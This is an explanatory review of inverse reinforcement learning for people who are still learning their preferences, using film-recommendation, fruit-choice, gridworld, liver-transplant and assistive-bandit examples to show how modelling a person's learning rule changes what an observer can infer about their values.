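# Inferring people's values while they are still learning

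## How values are inferred from behaviour, and where learning enters

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a numerical reward and searches for the behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward, or what someone is trying to achieve, from their behaviour. Researchers have used such methods to study animals, to have machines copy skilled people, and to work out what people want when nobody can write it down. Nearly all the methods assume that the person observed already knows what they want and how to get it, apart from occasional mistakes. That assumption fails for anyone who is still learning, and a smaller body of work covers what an observer can infer about such a person.

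### A viewer who does not know yet

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user tries a range of genres before deciding that they enjoy thrillers most. The service is the observer and the user is the learner. What the user values is represented by a reward function, here a rule that scores films by how much the user enjoys them. The service tries to infer this rule from choices the user makes using their current guess at it. The service may not be able to observe the enjoyment itself. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), the service observes only whether the user accepts or rejects each suggestion.

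Real viewers are often in this position. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) followed more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film-recommendation site, for six months. They asked users how good they expected unseen films to be and how sure they were. People were more likely to watch a film when they expected it to be better, and when they were surer of that expectation. When users had been very unsure, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. Watching one film also seemed to change what people expected of similar ones.

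An unwatched film is weak evidence of dislike. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) records people's expected rating for each unseen film and how certain they are of it, on a scale from 1 to 5. With both numbers, an analyst can distinguish someone who avoids horror because they know they hate it from someone who has no idea whether they would. Most observers have neither number and must infer values from choices alone.

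### The basic terms

A state, s, is the situation in which a person chooses, such as the time, who else is on the sofa and which films are on the screen. An action, a, is what they do there. The probability of each next state, s′, depends on s and a, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) gives each step a score. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy is stationary if it stays the same over time.

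Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and r₀, r₁, r₂ for the rewards at successive steps, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 0.9, an enjoyment ten steps away counts for about a third of the same enjoyment now. The Q-value of an action is the total a person can expect from taking it and then following a given policy:

Q(s, a) = the average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

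Here V(s′) is the expected total from the next state onwards. Watching the first episode of a long series may bring little reward tonight and still have a high Q-value. Q* is the Q-value when every later choice is the best possible.

If the state never changes, the problem shrinks to a bandit: a repeated choice among options, called arms, whose average rewards are at first unknown. Regret measures what not knowing has cost. After T choices it is

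Regret(T) = T × R(best arm) − [R(a₁) + R(a₂) + … + R(a_T)]

Suppose thrillers are worth 4 to a viewer, documentaries 3 and comedies 2. The viewer spends three evenings on comedies and three on documentaries, then watches only thrillers. Each comedy adds 2 to the viewer's regret and each documentary adds 1, because a thriller would have been worth that much more. Total regret stops growing at 9, so after a hundred evenings it averages 0.09 an evening. A learner whose average regret goes to zero over time is called a no-regret learner.

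### From behaviour back to reward

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. These inputs don't require the agent to have finished learning, but the algorithms introduced that restriction. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised every reward function under which it would be. Many reward functions meet that condition, so they added a rule of thumb for choosing the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives.

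Optimality is a lot to ask of a person. The usual relaxation is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are more likely but every action has some chance:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, b)), summing over all available actions b

β sets how reliably the person chooses the option they value more. Suppose a viewer is choosing between a thriller worth 4 to them and a documentary worth 3. At β = 0 they pick each half the time. At β = 1 they pick the thriller 73% of the time, and at β = 3 about 95%. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count this model as one of three standard ones. The others are strict optimality and maximal causal entropy, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied.

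Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the Boltzmann-rational model inside Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if that candidate were true:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

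Rescaling the result to sum to one gives the posterior. Suppose the observer thinks a viewer is equally likely to value thrillers at 4 and documentaries at 3, or the reverse. At β = 1, seeing the viewer choose one documentary shifts the odds to about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the viewer preferring documentaries. Three such choices in a row shift the odds to about 20 to 1.

Real problems have far too many candidate reward functions to tally this way, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled the posterior with a random walk through them, recomputing the best policy when a step changed it. Keeping the whole distribution is useful because quite different rewards can explain the same policy. At least three do in one of their small examples, and a method that returns a single answer would leave out the others.

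"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" assumes that the expert is maximising reward rather than exploring. It also assumes that the expert's policy is stationary, meaning it doesn't change over time, so the observer can treat each action as separate evidence and multiply the likelihoods. The expert may have acquired the policy by learning, as long as the learning is over. One of the paper's test agents had learned by trial and error and stopped somewhat short of the best policy. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered this agent's reward substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. That is decent evidence that the method can handle a learner who has nearly finished, but it has little bearing on someone who is still early in learning, such as a person in their first month with a film service.

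### Why even a perfect expert leaves the reward open

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour even when nobody is learning, and learning adds to this difficulty. If every outcome has the same reward, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward fits any behaviour. The Boltzmann-rational model rules this out in most cases, because a Boltzmann-rational viewer with a constant reward would choose uniformly at random, and few people do. Other ambiguities remain, since adding the same constant to every reward does not change the choice probabilities, and neither does doubling every reward while halving β.

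Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a much larger family, known as reward shaping. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy stays the same. Suppose the state "in the middle of a series" has a potential of 5 and every other state has 0. Entering that state adds 5γ to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 5, which is discounted to 5γ, so the two cancel. Over any endless run of steps, all the added terms cancel except the potential of the starting state, which no choice can change. R′ may describe a person who loves getting into a series and hates coming to the end of one, while R describes a person with no such feelings, yet the two behave identically. Random slips don't help an observer tell them apart either,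 because shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the Boltzmann formula depends only on the differences between them. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind observed would determine it uniquely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes behaviour as determining a reward only "up to" a set of transformations, meaning that applying any of them to the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. Shaping is one of these transformations for both optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts.

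Skalse and Abate prove that, under all three standard models, the leftover ambiguity is harmless if the inferred reward is used only in the environment it was inferred from, but that no one can guarantee good results in a new environment. More varied evidence reduces the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that when experts' reward includes a bonus for randomness, observing them act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

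What an observer needs to infer also depends on its purpose. An observer that only has to copy an expert can use any reward that reproduces the behaviour. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses the harder aim of inferring values well enough to make better choices for people than they would make for themselves, which requires a good model of their mistakes. The difference matters when the person is still learning, because a service that copies a viewer's choices from the first month also copies all the false starts.

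Wiewiora (2011) proved that a reinforcement learner who receives shaping rewards based on a potential function makes the same updates throughout learning as one who receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q-values raised by that potential. An observer may therefore be unable to tell whether someone likes being in the middle of a series or just began with high expectations of it.

### What a person may be learning, and how they may learn it badly

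Suppose a viewer would enjoy thrillers most, but passes over one and plays a comedy. They may still be learning what they like, in which case their estimate of R is wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of someone who keeps rearranging a desk to find out what suits them.

The viewer might instead know that they love thrillers but wrongly believe that playing one will fill the home page with gore for a month. Their error is then in the probabilities of the next state, which describe how the world responds. Or they might be right about both their tastes and the world but not have worked out how to act on them. Every night they start with a short comedy, and then it is too late for the film they wanted. In this case, R and the next-state probabilities are correct, but the Q-values are wrong.

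An observer who attributes the choice to the wrong source can badly misjudge the viewer's values. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the discount factor or in the model of how the world responds can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The observer runs this risk when a viewer has a false belief about the home page, because the observer will normally compute Q-values from how the page really works.

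People also differ in how they learn. A learning rule is the procedure by which a learner changes their estimates or policy after each experience. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, split their model of a learner into an estimation rule, which turns past experience into current estimates, and a decision rule, which turns those estimates into a choice. Biased updating is a fault in the estimation rule. For example, one dreadful musical might lower a viewer's estimate of musicals for years, while three decent ones don't change it. Too little exploration is a fault in the decision rule. The viewer turns down the genre they would like best because their current estimate of it is low, so they get no experience that could raise the estimate. Random choice also belongs to the decision rule, and may just be a mistake, such as pressing the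 wrong button on the remote control. In the model of Yao and colleagues, the decision rule can also add a bonus or penalty for unfamiliar options, which covers both curious and wary viewers.

### Why random slips are the wrong kind of error

The stationary expert has nothing left to learn and follows one fixed policy, which is optimal or nearly so apart from random mistakes. Their choices are modelled as noisy responses to the true Q\*, computed from the true reward and the true workings of the world, so the model cannot represent a person with a wrong estimate of any of these. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that Boltzmann rationality "is not itself a model of learning or exploration".

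Slips are also independent of one another, so they average out with enough data, but a learner's errors may not. Chan and colleagues call these errors "stateful and self-reinforcing". Yao and colleagues likewise reject treating a learner's inaccurate feedback as random noise, because it depends on what the person has already tried. If a viewer gave up on thrillers after one bad film, another year of data will only make the observer more certain that the viewer dislikes thrillers. Biased updating causes a similar problem, because the learner keeps making choices based on the wrong estimate.

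Even a learner's random choices can affect their later ones, whereas an expert's random slips don't. If a learner picks a film at random and happens to love it, they revise their estimates of what they like, which changes the choices that follow.

Because the Bayesian formula multiplies the probabilities of the individual choices, their order in a bandit does not affect the posterior. Ten comedies followed by ten thrillers give the same posterior as ten thrillers followed by ten comedies, though most people would guess that these two viewers had ended up with different tastes. Lowering β to allow for early experiments does not help, because it equally weakens the evidence from later, settled choices. Developers of language models take a similar shortcut when they fit a reward model to people's judgements of the models' answers. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that people's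 preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, while the method treats those labels as independent.

Adding more psychology to the model of the expert is not enough by itself to infer the values of someone who is still learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier work on uncertain, biased or misinformed people still assumed a policy that stays fixed over time. If the learner's memory counts as part of the state, a viewer who always responds in the same way to the same history of enjoyments and disappointments does have a fixed policy. But the observer cannot see that history, only which films the viewer played. To infer from those choices what the viewer now expects of each genre, the observer needs both a guess at the reward and a learning rule.

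## Putting a learning rule into the inference

In *Accounting for Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) kept the Bayesian formula of Ramachandran and Amir but dropped the assumptions that the person's policy is fixed and that each action is separate evidence. For every candidate reward, their observer simulates a learner who has that reward and goes through the same experiences as the real person. The observer raises a candidate's probability when its simulated learner would have been likely to act as the person did.

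### One simulated learner for each candidate reward

The evidence arrives as trajectories. A trajectory is one attempt at a task from start to finish, listing the states the person passed through and what they did in each. Before the first trajectory, every simulated learner has the same starting estimates of the Q-values. The observer then repeats four steps:

1. Convert each simulated learner's current estimates into choice probabilities, using the Boltzmann formula.
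2. Find the probability of each action the person took in the next trajectory, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Multiply each candidate's current probability by its result from step 2, then rescale so that the probabilities of all the candidates sum to one.
4. Put every simulated learner through the trajectory the person has just had. Each one scores the outcomes by its own reward and updates its estimates using the learning rule.

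Write ξₙ for the nth trajectory, and Q̂ₙ for the estimates that a learner with reward R would have just before it. Steps 1 to 3 are then

P(R | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(R | ξ₁, …, ξₙ₋₁) × Π exp(βQ̂ₙ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ̂ₙ(s, b))

with the product running over the states and actions in ξₙ, and the sum over the actions b available in each state. The formula for experts has Q\* where this one has Q̂ₙ. Because Q̂ₙ depends on everything that happened earlier, the order of events now affects the posterior.

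The observer never has to work out the best policy for any candidate reward. With the learning rules below, it also doesn't need to know the probabilities of the next state, because the simulated learners update on what actually happened. It does need to see each outcome, but not how much the person enjoyed it, because each candidate reward assigns the outcome a value.

### Three learning rules

Giles and Chan call their first rule Q-learning. After each step, the learner moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards what that step suggests it is worth:

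Q̂(s, a) ← Q̂(s, a) + α[r + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, V̂(s′) is what the learner expects from the next state onwards, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The bracketed term is the learner's surprise, or prediction error. In textbook Q-learning, V̂(s′) is the estimate for the best next action. Giles and Chan instead average the estimates for all the next actions, weighting each by how likely the learner is to take that action. This version is usually called Expected Sarsa, and van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2009) analysed it in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa*.

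Under direct evaluation, the learner estimates the value of taking an action in a given state by averaging the discounted total rewards that followed each time they did so. The first experience therefore replaces the starting estimate completely.

The temporal difference method TD(λ) also passes each surprise back to earlier steps, multiplying it by γλ for each step back. With γ = 0.98 and λ = 0.5, an action taken three steps before a surprise gets about 12% of the correction. Only the latest action is corrected when λ = 0, while at λ = 1 the correction shrinks only by γ per step and the learner behaves much like one who uses direct evaluation.

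The same behaviour can mean different things under different learning rules. Suppose someone turns left at a junction, opens a box, finds an apple, and turns left again on the next attempt. Under direct evaluation, the apple has already changed their estimate for turning left, so the second left turn suggests that they like apples. Under Q-learning with estimates that start at zero, the apple has changed only the estimate for opening the box, so the second left turn is not evidence about whether they like apples.

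### The apple and the banana

Giles and Chan use a setting with two fruits. Suppose action A gives an apple 90% of the time and a banana otherwise, and action B gives a banana 90% of the time and an apple otherwise. The person likes one fruit, worth +1 to them, and dislikes the other, worth −1. The observer considers the two preferences equally likely, and β is 1.

The person picks B, happens to get an apple, and picks B again. An expert knows the odds, so for an expert who likes apples, B is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 and A is worth +0.8. This expert picks B with probability 1/(1 + e^1.6), or about 0.168. An expert who likes bananas picks B with probability 0.832.

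A learner whose estimates start at zero makes the first choice at random. If they pick B and get an apple, direct evaluation sets their estimate for B to +1 if they like apples and −1 if they don't, while their estimate for A stays at zero. They then pick B again with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.731, if they like apples, and about 0.269 if they don't.

| | Likes apples | Likes bananas |
|---|---|---|
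| Expert picks B twice | 0.168 × 0.168 = 0.028 | 0.832 × 0.832 = 0.692 |
| Learner picks B, gets an apple, picks B again | 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.366 | 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.134 |

If the person is an expert, the probability that they prefer apples is 0.028/(0.028 + 0.692), or about 4%. If they are a learner, it is 0.366/(0.366 + 0.134), or about 73%. The probabilities differ because an expert who likes apples would have had to make the same unlikely mistake twice, whereas a learner who likes apples got an apple from B and so chose B again.

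The strength of the conclusion depends on the learning rule. If the learner uses Q-learning with α = 0.5, the apple moves their estimate for B only half as far, and the probability that they prefer apples is 62%. Under direct evaluation, if their second choice of B gives a banana, the average for B returns to zero whichever fruit they like. Their third choice is then random again, so the posterior stays at 73%. After many more tries, the learner's estimates approach the expert's values, and the two models lead to nearly the same inferences from any further choices.

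### Why a change of behaviour is informative

An expert's choices depend on what each action is worth on average. Watching the expert for longer gives more precise estimates of the same few differences between these averages, but it reveals nothing about a reward that leaves those differences unchanged. A learner's choices depend on what has just happened to them, so whether they come back after getting an apple or a banana reveals how they felt about that fruit. Giles and Chan describe the expert as answering one highly informative question, how to do the task nearly as well as possible, and the learner as answering many less informative questions about their experiences so far.

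Mutual information is the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. In the fruit example, an expert's first choice provides 0.35 bits of information about which fruit they like. A learner's first choice provides none, and their second provides 0.16. The expert is therefore more informative here, as one would expect when the question is which of two actions a person prefers.

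A learner's choices are more informative than an expert's when candidate rewards differ in ways that don't affect the expert's choices. Suppose a second person enjoys both fruits, with an apple worth 3 to them and a banana worth 1. Each fruit is worth 2 more to them than to the apple lover above. An expert with these tastes still values A at 1.6 more than B, so no amount of expert behaviour can distinguish the two people. Their choices do differ if they are learners whose value estimates start at zero. If the first B produces a banana, the person who dislikes bananas picks B again 27% of the time, while the person who enjoys them does so 73% of the time, because B turned out better than expected.

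Adding 2 to every outcome of a one-step task is a simple case of reward shaping, which changes rewards without changing an expert's behaviour. Giles and Chan built an environment in which the candidate rewards differed by shaping. The expert's behaviour revealed nothing about which candidate was true, but with a learner at β = 5, the observer's posterior on the true reward went to 1. This is the clearest demonstration that a learner can reveal more than an expert, because extra data or a better algorithm could not have helped an observer watching the expert. All the extra information comes from the period of learning, since a learner whose estimates have settled also behaves identically under every shaped version of their reward.

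Two results from other settings fit this explanation. Cao and colleagues needed more than one expert policy to resolve the ambiguity, and a learner produces many policies in a single environment. In bandits, an expert who always plays the best arm shows nothing about how bad the other arms are. But Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that an observer who knows the learning algorithm can infer every arm's average reward from one learner's choices, even without seeing the rewards.

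### Gridworlds and random environments

Shaped rewards are the hardest case for an expert, so they don't show how often learners reveal more than experts. Giles and Chan also used a gridworld, in which the simulated person moves between squares on a five-by-five board. There were 25 candidate rewards, each with a prior probability of 4%. Trajectories began on a random square and lasted at most 100 steps, and γ was 0.98.

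Learners were more informative than experts at β = 2 but less informative at β = 10. Which group is more informative therefore depends on how reliably people choose what they think is best. Experts are very informative about this kind of task when they make few slips, but much less so when they make many.

Adding noise to the gridworld made the experts less informative but seemed to make the Q-learners more informative. Giles and Chan suspect that noise slowed the Q-learners down, so they changed their behaviour more often. Noise made little difference to learners who used direct evaluation, who generally revealed less than Q-learners. Much of what they revealed came early, when a person has had few experiences and it is easier to tell which of them led to a given choice.

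The random environments had three to six states, and γ was 0.5. A single trajectory from a learner carried less information than one from an expert. But an expert's trajectories largely repeat one another, so the total information from Q-learners overtook the experts' total at every size of environment, usually within the first 30 trajectories. A higher β generally made single trajectories more informative but lowered the total, since a person who keeps to a nearly perfect route reveals little about rewards elsewhere.

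Giles and Chan describe their result as holding "in some small examples". Their comparison is fairly demanding, though, because the experts also made random slips, which are informative and made them harder for the learners to beat than perfect experts would have been. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that in some cases perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals something.

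### What the wrong model costs

An observer benefits from the extra information a learner's behaviour provides only if it models the person as learning. In the gridworld, when the observer treated a learner as an expert, its posterior on the true reward was barely above the 4% prior after 181 trajectories. As in the smaller fruit example, the person's early choices made sense given their experience at the time, but the observer counted them as evidence of settled tastes.

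Mistakes about the details of learning matter much less. When the learner used TD(λ) with λ = 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward a posterior probability of at least 20%, compared with 4% for a random guess among the 25 candidates. So an observer may not need to know exactly how far back a person assigns credit for a surprise. The results also suggested that inference about learners is less sensitive to β than inference about experts, but Giles and Chan did not test this directly because they always gave the observer the correct β.

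Chan, Critch and Dragan found the same pattern with people who have a fixed bias, such as short-sightedness or undue optimism, and are not learning. They simulated these biases in random environments with 64 candidate rewards. An observer that assumed a biased person was only making random mistakes could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed random mistakes.

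They also found that most of the biases, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, provided the observer modelled the bias correctly. In one example, a driver has to merge into traffic. A rational driver behaves the same way whether they prefer to go fast or slowly. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, while one who prefers to go slowly merges and stays in lane. As with learners, the departure from ideal behaviour is informative because it varies with what the person values.

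Both studies show that an observer can tolerate some error in its model of the learner if the model comes from the right family. A person may learn in a way that no setting of λ describes, and the test with λ gives no reason to expect the same tolerance in that case. Giles and Chan suggest that an observer could infer the learning algorithm, from a family of possibilities, along with the reward. The observer would then have to simulate a separate learner for each pair of reward and learning rule, and some pairs would predict the same behaviour.

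### Starting estimates and unseen outcomes

The results with shaped rewards depend on knowing what the learner expected at the start. If the person who enjoys both fruits began by expecting 2 from each action instead of zero, a banana worth 1 would disappoint them, and they would pick B again only 27% of the time. That is the same rate as for the person who dislikes bananas and began at zero, so the observer can no longer tell the two apart.

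The same problem arises beyond the fruit example. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaped rewards and different starting estimates holds for Q-learning and related rules. It extends to behaviour whenever choices depend only on differences between Q-values, as Boltzmann choices do. If the observer considers every starting estimate possible, the learner's advantage in the shaped environment disappears, except for the information in the observer's beliefs about people's starting estimates.

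The assumption that learning starts at zero is more doubtful for a person than for a computer program. Someone who joins a film service, for example, has already spent years learning which films they like. Zero may not fit best even in laboratory tasks. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* reports an experiment in which people chose between options that could win or lose points. When wins and losses occurred in the same context, starting estimates of 0.5 for the winning options and −0.5 for the losing ones fitted people's choices better than zero did.

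The observer also has to see what happened to the learner. Suppose it knows the odds for each action and sees the person pick B twice, but does not see the fruit. Someone who likes apples would probably have got a banana, and would pick B again with probability 0.1 × 0.731 + 0.9 × 0.269 = 0.315. For someone who likes bananas, the probability is 0.685. The probability that the person prefers apples falls from 73% to 32%, so the observer now favours the opposite conclusion from the same two choices. Averaging over unseen outcomes is still correct, but it loses the unlikely outcome that made the second choice revealing. The observer also needs to know the odds, which it did not need when it could see the fruit.

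### Larger sets of rewards, and real decisions

Giles and Chan computed the posterior exactly, which is practical with 25 candidates. If each of the 25 squares could have any of four reward values, there would be about 10¹⁵ candidates, each with its own simulated learner. Methods for inferring an expert's rewards can handle large sets by approximation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, but assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert whose actions are independent once the optimal Q-values are known. For learners, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) estimates the reward with a neural network, assuming that the person improves their policy by small gradient steps.

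Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, stayed closer to the Bayesian approach and relaxed several of the restrictions at once. They study decisions about which waiting patient should receive a donated liver. They describe each possible match by eight features, such as the patient's age and whether the patient is on life support. The reward is a weighted sum of these features plus noise, and the weights can take any value. The decision-maker doesn't know the true weights but has a belief about them, represented by a bell-shaped distribution. The decision-maker draws a set of weights from this distribution, chooses according to them, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule after experiencing the result.

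The observer sees the features and the choices, but not the rewards or the beliefs. It starts with a guess at the true weights and the decision-maker's initial belief. Given that guess, it samples rewards and beliefs that could have led to the observed choices. It then adjusts the guess to make those samples more probable, and repeats. The method doesn't need a short list of candidates, known starting estimates or visible rewards, but it does assume a specific form for the reward, the beliefs and the updating, and it needs a prior over the starting belief.

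Hüyük and colleagues tested the method on simulated decision-makers choosing among real patients. Three of the decision-makers updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as the method assumes. For these, the method's average error in estimating the true weights was 0.14 to 0.15, compared with 0.22 to 0.27 for Ramachandran and Amir's method, which treats the decision-maker as an expert. Setting all the weights equal gave an error of 0.48. There were only five runs, and the standard errors on the expert method's figures were 0.11 to 0.18, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

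The advantage shrank when the learner didn't follow the assumed rule. For a learner who moved steadily towards the true weights, the errors were 0.23 with the learning model and 0.27 with the expert model. For one who learned and then partly forgot, the errors were almost equal, at 0.246 and 0.251.

A second version of the method has no updating rule and assumes only that beliefs change smoothly. It was much better at following a learner who knew nothing until a certain date and then knew everything. Its average error about that learner's beliefs was 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the version that assumed Bayesian updating, which did about as badly as assuming equal weights throughout. However, the second version doesn't estimate the true weights. It can describe what a person seems to value at each moment, but without a learning rule it can't infer from this what the person would value after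 learning more.

Hüyük and colleagues used the flexible version on records of American liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. They found that creatinine and INR, blood measures related to kidney function and clotting, gained importance during the 2000s. In 2002 the transplant system had introduced a severity score that relies heavily on both. Their importance fell towards the end of that decade, as exceptions to the score became more common, and rose again from 2015, when an official cap on exceptions took effect. The method had no information about any of these events. These results are good evidence that the method can detect changes in priorities, but weaker evidence that it can recover what a learner values, because a new guideline would shift doctors' choices in the same way even if they learned nothing from their own patients' results. Hüyük and colleagues say they don't claim that the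 method identifies a person's real intentions.

Giles and Chan did not test human subjects, and they leave open whether their learning rules describe people. Chan, Critch and Dragan explain that such tests are difficult because the experimenter has to know a person's true reward to judge whether an inference is correct. Inferring that reward from the person's behaviour or reports requires assumptions about the person's errors, and the test is supposed to check those assumptions. An experimenter who pays people for points can at least set the reward, and psychologists have used such tasks to measure how people learn.

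## Helping someone who is still finding out what they like

The observer in Giles and Chan's method only watches, but a film service also suggests films, which affects what viewers try and therefore what they learn. Chan and colleagues studied both watching and helping in bandit problems. In both cases the observer sees the learner's choices but not the rewards the learner experiences.

### Two versions of the problem

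In the inverse bandit, the learner pulls arms and the observer tries to infer from these pulls how rewarding each arm is. The observer has a model of the learner's strategy, which gives the probability of pulling each arm next, given the past pulls and rewards.

In the assistive bandit, the observer becomes an assistant, such as a household robot, that decides which arm to pull. Each round has three steps:

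1. The learner requests an arm, based on the rewards they have received so far.
2. The assistant pulls that arm or a different one. It has seen every request and every pull, but none of the rewards.
3. The learner sees which arm the assistant pulled and receives the reward.

The assistant aims to minimize the regret of the arms actually pulled. It can match the learner's performance by granting every request. To do better, it must infer from those requests what the learner has been experiencing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an easier case, in which the person knows their preference in every round and the assistant sees the reward.

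Chan and colleagues simulated bandits with four arms. Each arm pays 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise pays 0, and the four probabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They used five kinds of learner:

- An epsilon-greedy learner picks the arm with the best average so far, except that 10% of the time they pick at random.
- A win-stay-lose-shift learner stays with the last arm pulled if it paid, and otherwise switches to another at random.
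- A Thompson-sampling learner picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.
- An upper-credible-limit (UCL) learner favours arms they are unsure about and chooses with some randomness. Researchers have used this strategy as a model of how people play bandits.
- A Gittins-index learner follows the best possible strategy for someone who discounts future rewards.

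For comparison, they also simulated an expert who knows the probabilities and picks the best arm except for occasional random choices.

### What five choices reveal

Chan and colleagues first tested passive inference. After five choices, they computed the observer's posterior over the four probabilities and took the logarithm of its density at the true values. The prior scores zero on this measure, so a negative score means that the choices made the observer's estimate worse.

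| Learner | Observer has the right model | Observer assumes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| UCL | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

Correctly modeling the epsilon-greedy learner makes the true values about 1.6 times as probable as under the prior, while assuming the learner is an expert makes them about 0.8 times as probable. According to the paper's text, the learners for whom the expert model does worse than the prior are epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, but the UCL learner has the lowest result in the paper's own figures.

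Modelling the learner correctly doesn't always help much. Five choices by a Thompson-sampling or UCL learner reveal almost nothing about what the learner likes, because these learners choose quite randomly at first. In these cases, the correct model mainly keeps the observer from drawing false conclusions. Five choices by an expert, correctly modelled, score 1.55.

### How copying can make a mistake permanent

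An assistant can help an expert simply by pulling whichever arm the expert has requested most often. Since the expert's mistakes are independent, the best arm soon becomes the most requested and remains so. Chan and colleagues proved that the expected total regret stays finite however long this continues.

They also proved that the same method can fail permanently with a greedy learner, who always requests the arm with the best average so far. Suppose a viewer knows that a documentary is worth 0.5 to them. A thriller is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, so thrillers are better on average. The viewer tries a thriller first. If it is bad, which happens with probability 0.3, their average for thrillers is zero, so they ask for a documentary.

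The service has now had one request for each genre. If it breaks ties by following the latest request, it plays the documentary, and the viewer learns nothing about thrillers. The viewer then asks for another documentary, so documentaries have more requests, and neither the viewer nor the service will ever try a thriller again. They lose an average of 0.2 every evening from then on.

A greedy viewer could get stuck like this without any help, and a service that only counts requests does nothing to rescue them.

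The service can avoid this by sometimes playing each genre whatever the viewer asks for. It could keep doing this indefinitely but less and less often, so that the average enjoyment lost per evening shrinks towards zero. The occasional thrillers bring the viewer's average for the genre close to 0.7, and the viewer starts asking for them. Chan and colleagues proved that an assistant of this kind brings average regret to zero for any learner who requests the arm with the best average more often than any other. The assistant only has to give the learner enough experience for their requests to be worth following, and doesn't need to know in advance which arm is best.

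### Explore, observe, exploit

Chan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train neural networks as assistants. The training program had access to the simulated rewards, but the networks received only the requests and pulls. Each game lasted 50 rounds.

In one version of the game, the assistant either pulls an arm itself or lets the learner choose, and it sees the learner's choice only when it lets them choose. The trained assistants first pulled the arms about equally often, which gave the learner a good estimate of each. Then they let the learner choose and observed their choices, and for the remaining rounds they pulled the arm they judged best. An assistant trained to help an expert skipped the exploration, because an expert has nothing left to learn about the arms.

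This order makes sense because the first five choices reveal little, and an observer can infer more from a learner's choices once the learner has tried everything. A film service following this order would show a new viewer a sample of every genre before inferring much from their choices.

### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor strategy for someone acting alone. Suppose one arm pays 70% of the time and another pays 40%. The learner switches after every loss, so they leave the better arm after 30% of its pulls and the worse arm after 60%. In the long run they spend a third of their pulls on the worse arm, and more experience never reduces that share.

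However, the learner's requests reveal every reward. If they ask for the arm that the assistant has just pulled, the reward was 1, and if they ask for a different one, it was 0. The assistant can therefore use any strategy, including the best one. In the simulations, an assisted win-stay-lose-shift learner had an average regret of 3.5 over 50 rounds, compared with 3.2 for the Gittins index, the best unassisted strategy. Chan and colleagues attribute the small gap to imperfect training of the assistant.

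This result depends on the assistant being free to override requests. When the learner's choice takes effect, they may have to pull a poor arm to reveal information, which makes the strategy much less attractive. The result also depends on rewards being all or nothing. A viewer who stays with a genre after any tolerable film does not reveal how much they enjoyed it.

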